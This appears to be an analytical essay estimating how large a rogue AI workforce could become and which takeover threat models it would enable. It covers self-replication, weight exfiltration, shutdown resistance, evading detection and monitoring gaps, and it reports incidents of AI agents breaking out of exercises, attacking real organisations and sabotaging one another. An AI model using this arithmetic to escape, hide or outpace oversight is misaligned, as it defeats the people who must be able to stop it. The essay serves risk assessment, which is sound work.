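An AI system with too few chips to hold the model in memory could not run it at a useful speed. Once it has enough chips, each extra copy needs memory only for its own context, so it can add many copies with few extra chips until they run out of arithmetic capacity. Storing the 10-trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight halves its size to 5 terabytes, which just fits on eight servers of eight H100s each. If each copy's context takes 25 gigabytes, as in the AI 2027 forecast, the remaining memory has room for four copies. Another eight servers could use all their memory for contexts, adding about 205 copies for the same rent.

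The last column of the table affects how hard the AI would be to shut down. If the model has 10 trillion weights, 10,000 H100s can be divided into at most 80 sets that each run it independently, so the authorities would have to find at most 80 sites. With a 70-billion-weight model there could be thousands of sets, each able to keep running after the others were shut down.

Splitting one large model across several sites avoids having all its chips in one place, but makes it slow because the servers have to work on each token one after another. A server with eight H100s reads about 26 terabytes a second, so reading 5 terabytes of weights one server at a time takes 0.19 seconds per token. Each copy therefore writes at most about five tokens a second, below Epoch AI's figure of eight for human thinking, and network delays between sites slow it further. A design that uses only part of its weights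 for each token would be faster.

### Paying the rent

In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes analysed "rogue replication" for METR, a scenario in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money and spend it on running more copies. They found no decisive barrier to an agent population equivalent to thousands or even millions of people. They estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. The analysis treats 10,000 H100 equivalents as the threshold for a large operation.

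At $2 an hour, $200 million a year rents about 11,400 H100s, so the revenue estimate reaches the threshold. At $3 an hour the same money rents 7,600 chips, which falls short, and at the roughly $12 an hour that Amazon charged in Milkweed's calculation it rents 1,900. These figures also assume that the agents spend everything on chips, but in a fraud on this scale they would usually have to pay people to move the money.

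Most of the cybercrime groups in Trend Micro's study earned no more than $500,000 a year, enough to rent 28 H100s for a year. The agents' fraud would have to bring in as much as 400 groups earning that amount.

The evidence on what agents can earn is much less impressive. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Four short runs can't rule out that a later model, or one willing to commit crimes, would do better. But the agents would need some income early, because $5,000 pays for one eight-chip server for only 13 days.

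A server like that costs $384 a day to rent. If it does the work of 117 people, it has to earn only $3.28 a day for each person's worth of work to cover the rent, so chip prices are hardly an obstacle. The obstacle for Opus 4.7 was that nobody paid it anything, and a thousand more copies with the same poor judgement about how to make money might also earn nothing.

If agents did earn more than their rent, their population could grow quickly. Suppose they start with one server, pay by the month, and spend all their income on renting more chips. If they earned twice the rent, the number of servers would double every month, and they would have 10,000 H100s after about ten months. If they earned 10 percent more than the rent, reaching that number would take just over six years. Both figures assume that income rises in proportion to the number of copies, which would no longer hold as the agents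 used up the easiest victims or customers.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed among themselves about how much the threat matters. More copies can do more work, but they also leave more traces and take more money from victims, who complain to banks and the police. Governments would probably find it easier to block payments for large amounts of computing power than to prevent fraud. But suppliers in many countries rent out chips, so even a serious effort to cut off the agents might only limit their numbers.

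Competition with AI companies would also limit a rogue population. OpenAI had about 174 times the threshold of 10,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a rogue population at that threshold could hardly keep up with a leading company in developing better models. Any danger from it would therefore have to come from what existing models can already do at that scale. A company could also set its own agents to hunt for the rogue ones.

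### Turning 10,000 H100 equivalents into people

The number of workers the threshold represents depends almost entirely on how computing power is converted into workers. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in autumn 2025, scaled down proportionally.

| Conversion | Workers for 10,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Brain comparison, working around the clock | 2,100 |
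| Brain comparison, eight-hour days | 7,300 |
| Token count, 8 million tokens per day's work | 50,000 |
| Token count, Epoch AI's median | 146,000 |
| Token count, 800,000 tokens per day's work | 500,000 |

Even the lowest figure is twice the thousand people in RAND's highest level, and the range fits the "thousands" in the METR analysis better than the "millions". To match a million people, each chip would have to do the work of 100, which is possible only near the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval.

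These ratios come from a company that serves huge numbers of requests on well-connected chips. An AI system on scattered rented machines would probably waste more of their capacity. It would also have to use part of its labour to keep itself running, which includes earning the rent and replacing machines that somebody has switched off. If that took half of its labour, the median would fall to 73,000.

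### Whether models can copy themselves

To replicate on its own, an AI needs several skills in sequence, and the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests them separately. Its 20 task families cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one task, an agent must install a copy of itself on another computer in a network, and the copy must then do the same. The institute ran the tasks in isolated environments, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors.

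In the second quarter of 2025 the institute tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. This standard is generous, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. None of the models got past a simple identity check of the kind banks use.

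The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and still had trouble setting up copies on new machines and keeping access. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate without being told to.

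A 60 percent success rate on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing the whole process. If each of the four areas were a single step with a 60 percent chance of success, all four would succeed in 13 percent of attempts. A model whose weights are already public can skip the first step, which raises the chance to 22 percent. Repeated attempts would raise it further, but outside a test each failure might alert someone. The institute itself thinks a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

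Anthropic has since tested the whole sequence. In experiments it published on 12 October 2026, models had to find vulnerable devices, copy themselves there and keep spreading without human help. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the results. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) could do the individual steps but struggled to complete them all in order. The downloadable GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security measures. Anthropic expected small models to replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

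Anthropic focused on badly secured consumer devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. It warned that nobody could centrally shut down a population of AI copies running on them, but expected the population to spread slowly. The copies would also have little computing power for their number. If each device did a trillion operations a second, a million devices would equal 500 H100s. Memory would be a tighter limit, because a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and cheap devices usually have far less. Copies confined to these devices would have to be very small models or rely on a larger model running elsewhere.

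### A scenario with a million rogue instances

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a much faster spread. In mid-2026 a company releases the weights of a model that can replicate itself in the cloud. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with money and instructions to earn more. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027, after the weights of a leading company's "Agent-2" leak. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they begin to monitor computing power instead.

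November 2026 has passed, and the scenario has not yet come true. In October, Anthropic was still describing self-replicating small models as something to expect in the coming months. A shortage of chips does not explain the delay. Suppose each of the 100,000 instances writes 45 tokens a second and the model is about as demanding as GPT-5. If the chips run at 30 percent of their peak, the top of Epoch AI's range, the instances need between 750 and 4,500 H100s in total. At $2 an hour each, these chips cost $13 million to $79 million a year, less than half of the $200 million calculated above.

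A million instances of Agent-2 running at the same speed would need about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, if the model has the 10 trillion weights that AI 2027's compute forecast gives the leading model of early 2027 and uses all of them for each token. That is nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and renting them would cost $26 billion a year. Running every copy at human thinking speed would still cost nearly $5 billion a year. A comment under the post, apparently by its author, acknowledges the problem and puts the maximum at a few million instances because the model is so large. Even that seems far too high unless the model is much smaller or the chips are stolen.

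Most of the scenario's instances also don't work together. By November 2026, 70 percent are trying to earn money, many of them for the people who launched them, and 20 percent are doing cyberwarfare for governments. Another 7 percent have miscellaneous goals, some of them benevolent. Only 3 percent, or about 3,000 instances, have destructive goals, which they got in different ways and from different people. The largest group that shares an aim and can coordinate would presumably be even smaller.

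## Which threat models a larger workforce makes feasible

If the 3,000 instances with destructive goals in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* worked together, they would outnumber the 1,000 people at the top of RAND's scale. This would make them very dangerous in some plans but little better than a small group in others, because extra copies can search more networks at once but can't make a delivery arrive sooner. Some writers nevertheless think that enough AI workers could defeat humanity whatever plan they chose.

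### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 Cold Takes essay that AI systems no more intelligent than people would be dangerous enough. Other writers had mostly worried about a system far more intelligent than any person, which could invent new weapons or manipulate anybody. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled people, comparable in size to humanity, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet from another planet.

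Several hundred million copies of a human-level system would be in a similar position. By Karnofsky's comparison, they would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so he thought there might soon be billions of them.

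Karnofsky argues that, to avoid being switched off, the copies would look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies, recruited with money, threats or promises, could rent it in their own names. The copies might also take over a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. He argues that governments would hesitate to attack a headquarters once it had enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

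In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of instances that think at 10 to 100 times human speed and surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thinks that if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, a competent security official might call it the most serious threat to a nation in a century.

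The lower end of Amodei's range, a million instances working at ten times human speed, is already realistic in terms of computing power. At 80 tokens a second each, ten times Epoch AI's figure for human thinking, they would produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in autumn 2025 was 19 trillion a day. Working at a hundred times human speed would take 800 tokens a second per instance, nearly four times the highest speed that Erdil calculated for a large model on Nvidia chips.

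Karnofsky's conclusion depends only on the number of AIs. Amodei's scenario adds speed and exceptional talent, so it could be dangerous even if Karnofsky were wrong that numbers are enough. Amodei finds it plausible that training could go wrong in some unforeseen way and produce a model with destructive and persistent aims. But he doesn't predict that the instances would attack, and he thinks people who consider an attack inevitable have mistaken a vague theory for proof.

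A large number of copies would be enough only if they were as skilled as people, shared an aim and ran on hardware that nobody else could switch off.

### Copies as skilled as people

Current AI systems fall short of the human-level ones Karnofsky imagined. OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four attempts to make money.

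Skill gaps hurt a workforce of copies more than a workforce of people. Suppose a plan needs ten skills and each worker has eight of them. A hundred people with different training would almost certainly have all ten between them, while a hundred copies of one model would all lack the same two. An AI system could fill the gap by hiring people or using another company's model, but any person it hired might reveal the plan.

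The gaps are closing quickly. The same OpenAI success rate was 13 percent in March, so an estimate based on this year's failures could soon be out of date.

### A shared aim

Karnofsky assumes the copies could coordinate, remarking only that they would have many ways to do it, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that he may be right. Hundreds of agents from two models joined the same effort within a day, though they shared only a test and a message board.

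Claude models also broke out of security exercises in 2026 and attacked real organisations, but Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop it.

Copies can also fight one another. LobsterBlog describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite a Python program in a different language. Nobody told them about the others. When their work conflicted, they took the interference for hostility, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing one another's processes. Every model in the experiment behaved this way.

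The difference is probably that the Hugging Face agents knew about one another and faced the same obstacle, while the three copies had separate tasks and did not know who else was there. Shared weights make copies react in similar ways, which can lead to cooperation or conflict. Copies are likely to meet more often as companies use more of them. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people.

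Amodei doubts the view that AI systems would form a balance of power, with well-behaved ones holding the others in check. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the methods could fail in all of them at once, and all the models might even derive from a few original ones. But if only 1 percent of instances became hostile and the rest helped to defend, the attackers would be outnumbered 99 to one. They could still win if attacking were much easier than defending, which Amodei considers possible with some technologies.

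### Hardware that nobody can switch off

Karnofsky's own assumptions suggest that a huge population of copies would need a much larger site than he expects. He thinks a relatively modest amount of secure property could house them, possibly underground. But if a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, an H100 running at its peak could support 20 copies, so 300 million copies would need 15 million H100s. That is three quarters of the 20 million H100 equivalents that companies had bought worldwide by the end of 2025. At the power use of OpenAI's data centres, the 15 million H100s would draw about 16 gigawatts.

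Running a million copies at one site would take 50,000 H100s and about 55 megawatts. Chips will become more efficient, and a million copies might be plenty, but even this site would need a large electricity supply and a chip supplier.

An AI system would also have to obtain its own weights. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI loss of control from public information, describes a scenario in which a leading company's agent starts trying to preserve itself after a routine training change. Over several weeks, it submits ordinary-looking requests for more computing power, uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers, and slowly multiplies. Researchers eventually notice the unusual resource use, but by then several copies are running elsewhere.

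*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, which a rogue system would struggle to find. This barrier could fall, because smaller models with public weights are improving quickly, and a capable system might train a smaller one to imitate it or run a different model. Suitable hardware would then be easier to find, but the copies that are easiest to hide are usually less capable.

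Karnofsky also considers a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available chips. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because one escaped system would find plenty of spare hardware and little competition for it. The five leading developers had about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, which left much of the world's hardware outside their control. But its owners use most of it and would notice if it stopped doing their work.

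### What limits a plan

Even if an AI system's workforce meets all of these conditions, what it can do depends on the bottleneck in its plan.

| What limits the plan | Example | Effect of ten times as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Searching thousands of networks for weak ones | Up to ten times as much work |
| Number of attempts | Trying an attack that seldom works | Better odds, unless attempts fail for the same reason |
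| Serial thinking | Working out a long design in which each step needs the last | None, but faster copies help |
| Waiting | Needing a reply, a delivery or a laboratory result | None, unless any one of many replies will do |
| Access and secrecy | Staying hidden inside a guarded network | More activity for defenders to notice |
| Judgement | Deciding which target is worth the risk | Little, if copies share the same mistakes |

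A shortage of workers limits plans that consist of many separate jobs, such as frauds that involve thousands of conversations at once. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) assesses how much AI helps human attackers by speed, scale and depth, and concludes that AI lets them work faster and against more of a victim's systems with fewer resources.

Cheap labour would also make it profitable to attack small organisations that nobody had bothered with before. Breaking into a network like the one in AISI's simulation would cost $1,000 to $2,000 with a human expert and about $142 with a model priced like Opus 4.6. A thief who expected to steal $500 from each victim would lose money with the expert but make a profit with the model.

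When a plan needs many attempts, the effect of extra copies depends on whether defenders can react between them. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success and a chance d of setting off an alarm that ends the operation. If the copies try one after another, then

chance of success before an alarm = p ÷ (p + d)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding (p) and a 2 percent chance of being detected (d), copies that try one at a time have a one in three chance of succeeding before an alarm stops them, however many copies there are. If 300 copies try at the same moment, the alarm comes too late to stop any of them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent, provided the attempts are independent. A large workforce therefore gains most from simultaneous attacks on many points.

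A larger workforce helps least when the plan requires staying hidden. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being noticed each day, ten copies have a 74 percent chance of all staying hidden for a month. A thousand copies have a 37 percent chance of all staying hidden for one day, and 10,000 have practically none. Each copy could do less to lower the risk, but then the extra copies would add little. They might also hide among an organisation's own agents, which is easier when the organisation has thousands.

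Extra copies can sometimes shorten a wait by starting many things at once. Suppose the time it takes someone to reply to a message is exponentially distributed with an average of 30 days. If ten people get the message and any one reply will do, the first arrives after three days on average, but any of the ten might report the message. Starting many things at once doesn't help when the plan depends on one particular person or on a chemical reaction that takes a fixed time.

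Judgement is harder to improve by adding copies. If 101 copies vote on a question and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but this falls to 2 percent if each copy has only a 40 percent chance. If they all make the same mistake, the vote is no better than one copy's opinion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all worried about a scorer that didn't exist, and talking to hundreds of others did not correct them.

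### One plan with different workforces

A single plan usually has several limits at once. Its duration can be written as

T = S ÷ s + P ÷ (N × s × e) + W

where S is the hours of work that must happen in sequence, P is the hours that can be shared out, and W is the time spent waiting. N is the number of workers and s is their speed, measured as the hours of human work that one worker does in an hour. The efficiency e is the share of their effort that is left after failures, repeated work and coordination. The first two terms are Amdahl's law with speed and efficiency added.

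A hypothetical spying operation needs 80,000 hours of work and 30 days of waiting, for example for people to answer messages. Two percent of the work, or 1,600 hours, has to happen in sequence. The work totals 40 person-years, eight times what RAND's ten-person criminal syndicate could do in six months.

The table assumes that people work 2,000 hours a year and lose no time to coordination, which favors them. It assumes that the copies work around the clock at an efficiency of 0.3.

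| Workforce | Serial work | Shared work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 0.8 years | 3.9 years | 30 days | 4.8 years |
| 1,000 people | 292 days | 14 days | 30 days | 11 months |
| 100 copies, speed 10 | 6.7 days | 10.9 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 1,000 copies, speed 10 | 6.7 days | 1.1 days | 30 days | 38 days |
| 10,000 copies, speed 10 | 6.7 days | 0.1 days | 30 days | 37 days |
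| 1,000 copies, speed 3 | 22 days | 3.6 days | 30 days | 56 days |

A thousand copies cut nearly five years to 38 days. Another 9,000 save only one more day, while halving the wait would save 15. A thousand people would need most of a year, because one person has to do the serial part, working more slowly and for fewer hours a day than a copy.

A speed of 10 is optimistic for present models. At GPT-5's rate of token use on software tasks, a copy writing 80 tokens a second would do 0.3 to 2.9 hours of human work per hour, even though it writes at ten times the speed of human thought. Heelan's timings suggest a speed of about 3 for a simulated network attack, so the table includes that figure.

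An efficiency of 0.3 looks reasonable for a moderate number of copies. If agents succeed at 35 percent of tasks, recognise every failure and start again, they do about a third as much useful work as perfect agents would. But efficiency probably falls as the group grows, as it did for the software teams that Zhan and colleagues tested. If it fell from 0.3 with 1,000 copies to 0.03 with 10,000, the extra 9,000 would save no time.

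The copies would need to do about 263,000 hours' worth of work, including wasted work. At Epoch AI's price of $1 to $10 per hour of human work, that would cost between $260,000 and $2.6 million. Human experts charging $50 to $100 an hour would cost $4 million to $8 million for about 80,000 hours. At the low end of the AI price range, a criminal syndicate with the $1 million budget RAND assumes could pay for a plan it could not otherwise afford.

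Adding copies speeds up a plan much more if almost none of the work has to be done in sequence. If the same 80,000 hours consisted of checking separate computers for weaknesses, with only 8 hours of work in sequence and no waiting, 1,000 copies would need about 27 hours and 10,000 would need about three and a half. An attacker with ten times as many chips would therefore be about eight times as fast.

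### Limits outside the AI system

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits of this kind matter far more than the abilities of AI systems. In a later guide to the essay, they argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the systems. An AI system therefore can't remove those limits by improving its own design.

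Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe speed limits at every stage between an invention and its widespread use, citing self-driving cars, which took decades. In the guide, he and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. If technologies people want take that long to spread, a large AI workforce might not change the world quickly either.

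The argument also applies to power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, identifies a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as central to the disagreement. People who expect superintelligence treat a more capable system as a more powerful one, while Narayanan and Kapoor think power depends on what institutions allow. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. On this view, Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would have no way to turn their ability into power until they acquired money, property and access, and people would have a chance to stop them at each of these steps.

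Slow adoption of AI can hold back defenders as well as attackers. An AI system can break into a hospital that hasn't adopted AI, retrained its staff or changed its rules, but the hospital needs to do some of these things to defend itself. Slow adoption could therefore leave old systems in place for attackers to exploit. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that institutions will adopt AI slowly but denies that gradual effects would show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

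Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right and AI persuades no better than a trained person, its copies could hold a million conversations at once. If one target in 10,000 gave in, there would be 100 victims.

According to the guide, controlling AI systems does not look particularly hard, even without solving the problem of giving them the right goals. OpenAI failed to control the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It had missed several warnings, so the failure may reflect its practice more than the difficulty of the problem. But a control that works only when a company reacts to every warning is a weak defence against thousands of agents.

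Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. When they wrote the guide in 2025, they thought the field was nowhere near that point. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, weakens that judgement. It doesn't refute their wider theory, since people still direct the research and the doubling is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the world changes.

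### Competing with experiments for chips

A narrower objection is to the idea that a large AI workforce could quickly make itself much more intelligent. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies already have enough researchers but lack computing power for experiments. Extra AI researchers would run on the same chips as the experiments, so the article concludes that a company should run no copies at all if their ideas were no better than those of the best people.

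Inference Magazine supports this with an estimate by a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who thought that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times faster. The estimate also allows a rough check of the conclusion. If speed grows as a fixed power of computing power, the exponent is about 0.7, and taking a tenth of the chips away from experiments would slow the research by about 7 percent. Running copies on those chips would be worthwhile if they sped up the rest of the work by at least 8 percent. They could do this by writing code and catching errors before they wasted computing power, even if they contributed no good research ideas.

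AI companies evidently agree, since OpenAI's research agents worked about eight times as many hours as its human researchers in October 2026. The magazine's broader point still holds, because more copies help only until experiments become the bottleneck, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario.

An attacker that used its existing skills would mostly avoid this problem. Searching for flaws in a program requires running it many times, which takes ordinary computers rather than a large share of the world's AI chips. An attacker that first wanted to become more intelligent, or to invent new weapons, would have more trouble avoiding it. Inference Magazine expects the pace of experiments to be the main limit in robotics, chip design and biomedical research too. In the formula, these delays are part of W, so extra copies can't shorten them. Karnofsky's copies might design a weapon in days but still need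 months or years to build and test it.

### Instance counts in developers' risk reports

Anthropic publishes assessments of the chance that its models could cause a catastrophe on their own. The assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, begins its definition of the threat with "an AI model with access to powerful affordances within an organization", where affordances are things the model can do there. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise bases the threat on heavy use of the model inside powerful organisations, and rates the risk as very low but not negligible.

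In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report lists eight ways a model might cause great harm, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, running secretly on Anthropic's machines and escaping to outside ones. Several would become easier with more copies, but the report doesn't define any of them by a number of instances.

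According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defines total risk as the expected harm from all the misaligned computations its models perform, minus the harm its safeguards prevent. If each instance contributes the same small amount, ten times as many instances carry ten times the risk. The total is harder to work out if instances cooperate, because the harm from one then depends on what the others are doing. Mowshowitz accepts the definition but doubts that anyone could use it to calculate the risk.

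Developers have paid more attention to whether a model can copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' rules for handling dangerous abilities, tracked autonomous replication. A test of that ability can show whether a population of copies could form, but not how many copies a particular attack would need.

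Anthropic also relies on large numbers as a safeguard. According to Mowshowitz, it argues that a misaligned model would have to think about an attack many times before succeeding once, so monitoring would catch it at least once. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of 300 independent attempts would be about 95 percent.

Mowshowitz doubts that the monitoring is good enough. He points out that 141,006 test runs had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and three of them led to attacks on real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its past tests after the events at OpenAI. If each run had even a one in 10,000 chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed was less than one in a million. The chance per run must have been far lower, or the monitoring missed them all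 for the same reason. Either way, a thousand more runs would hardly have made detection more likely.
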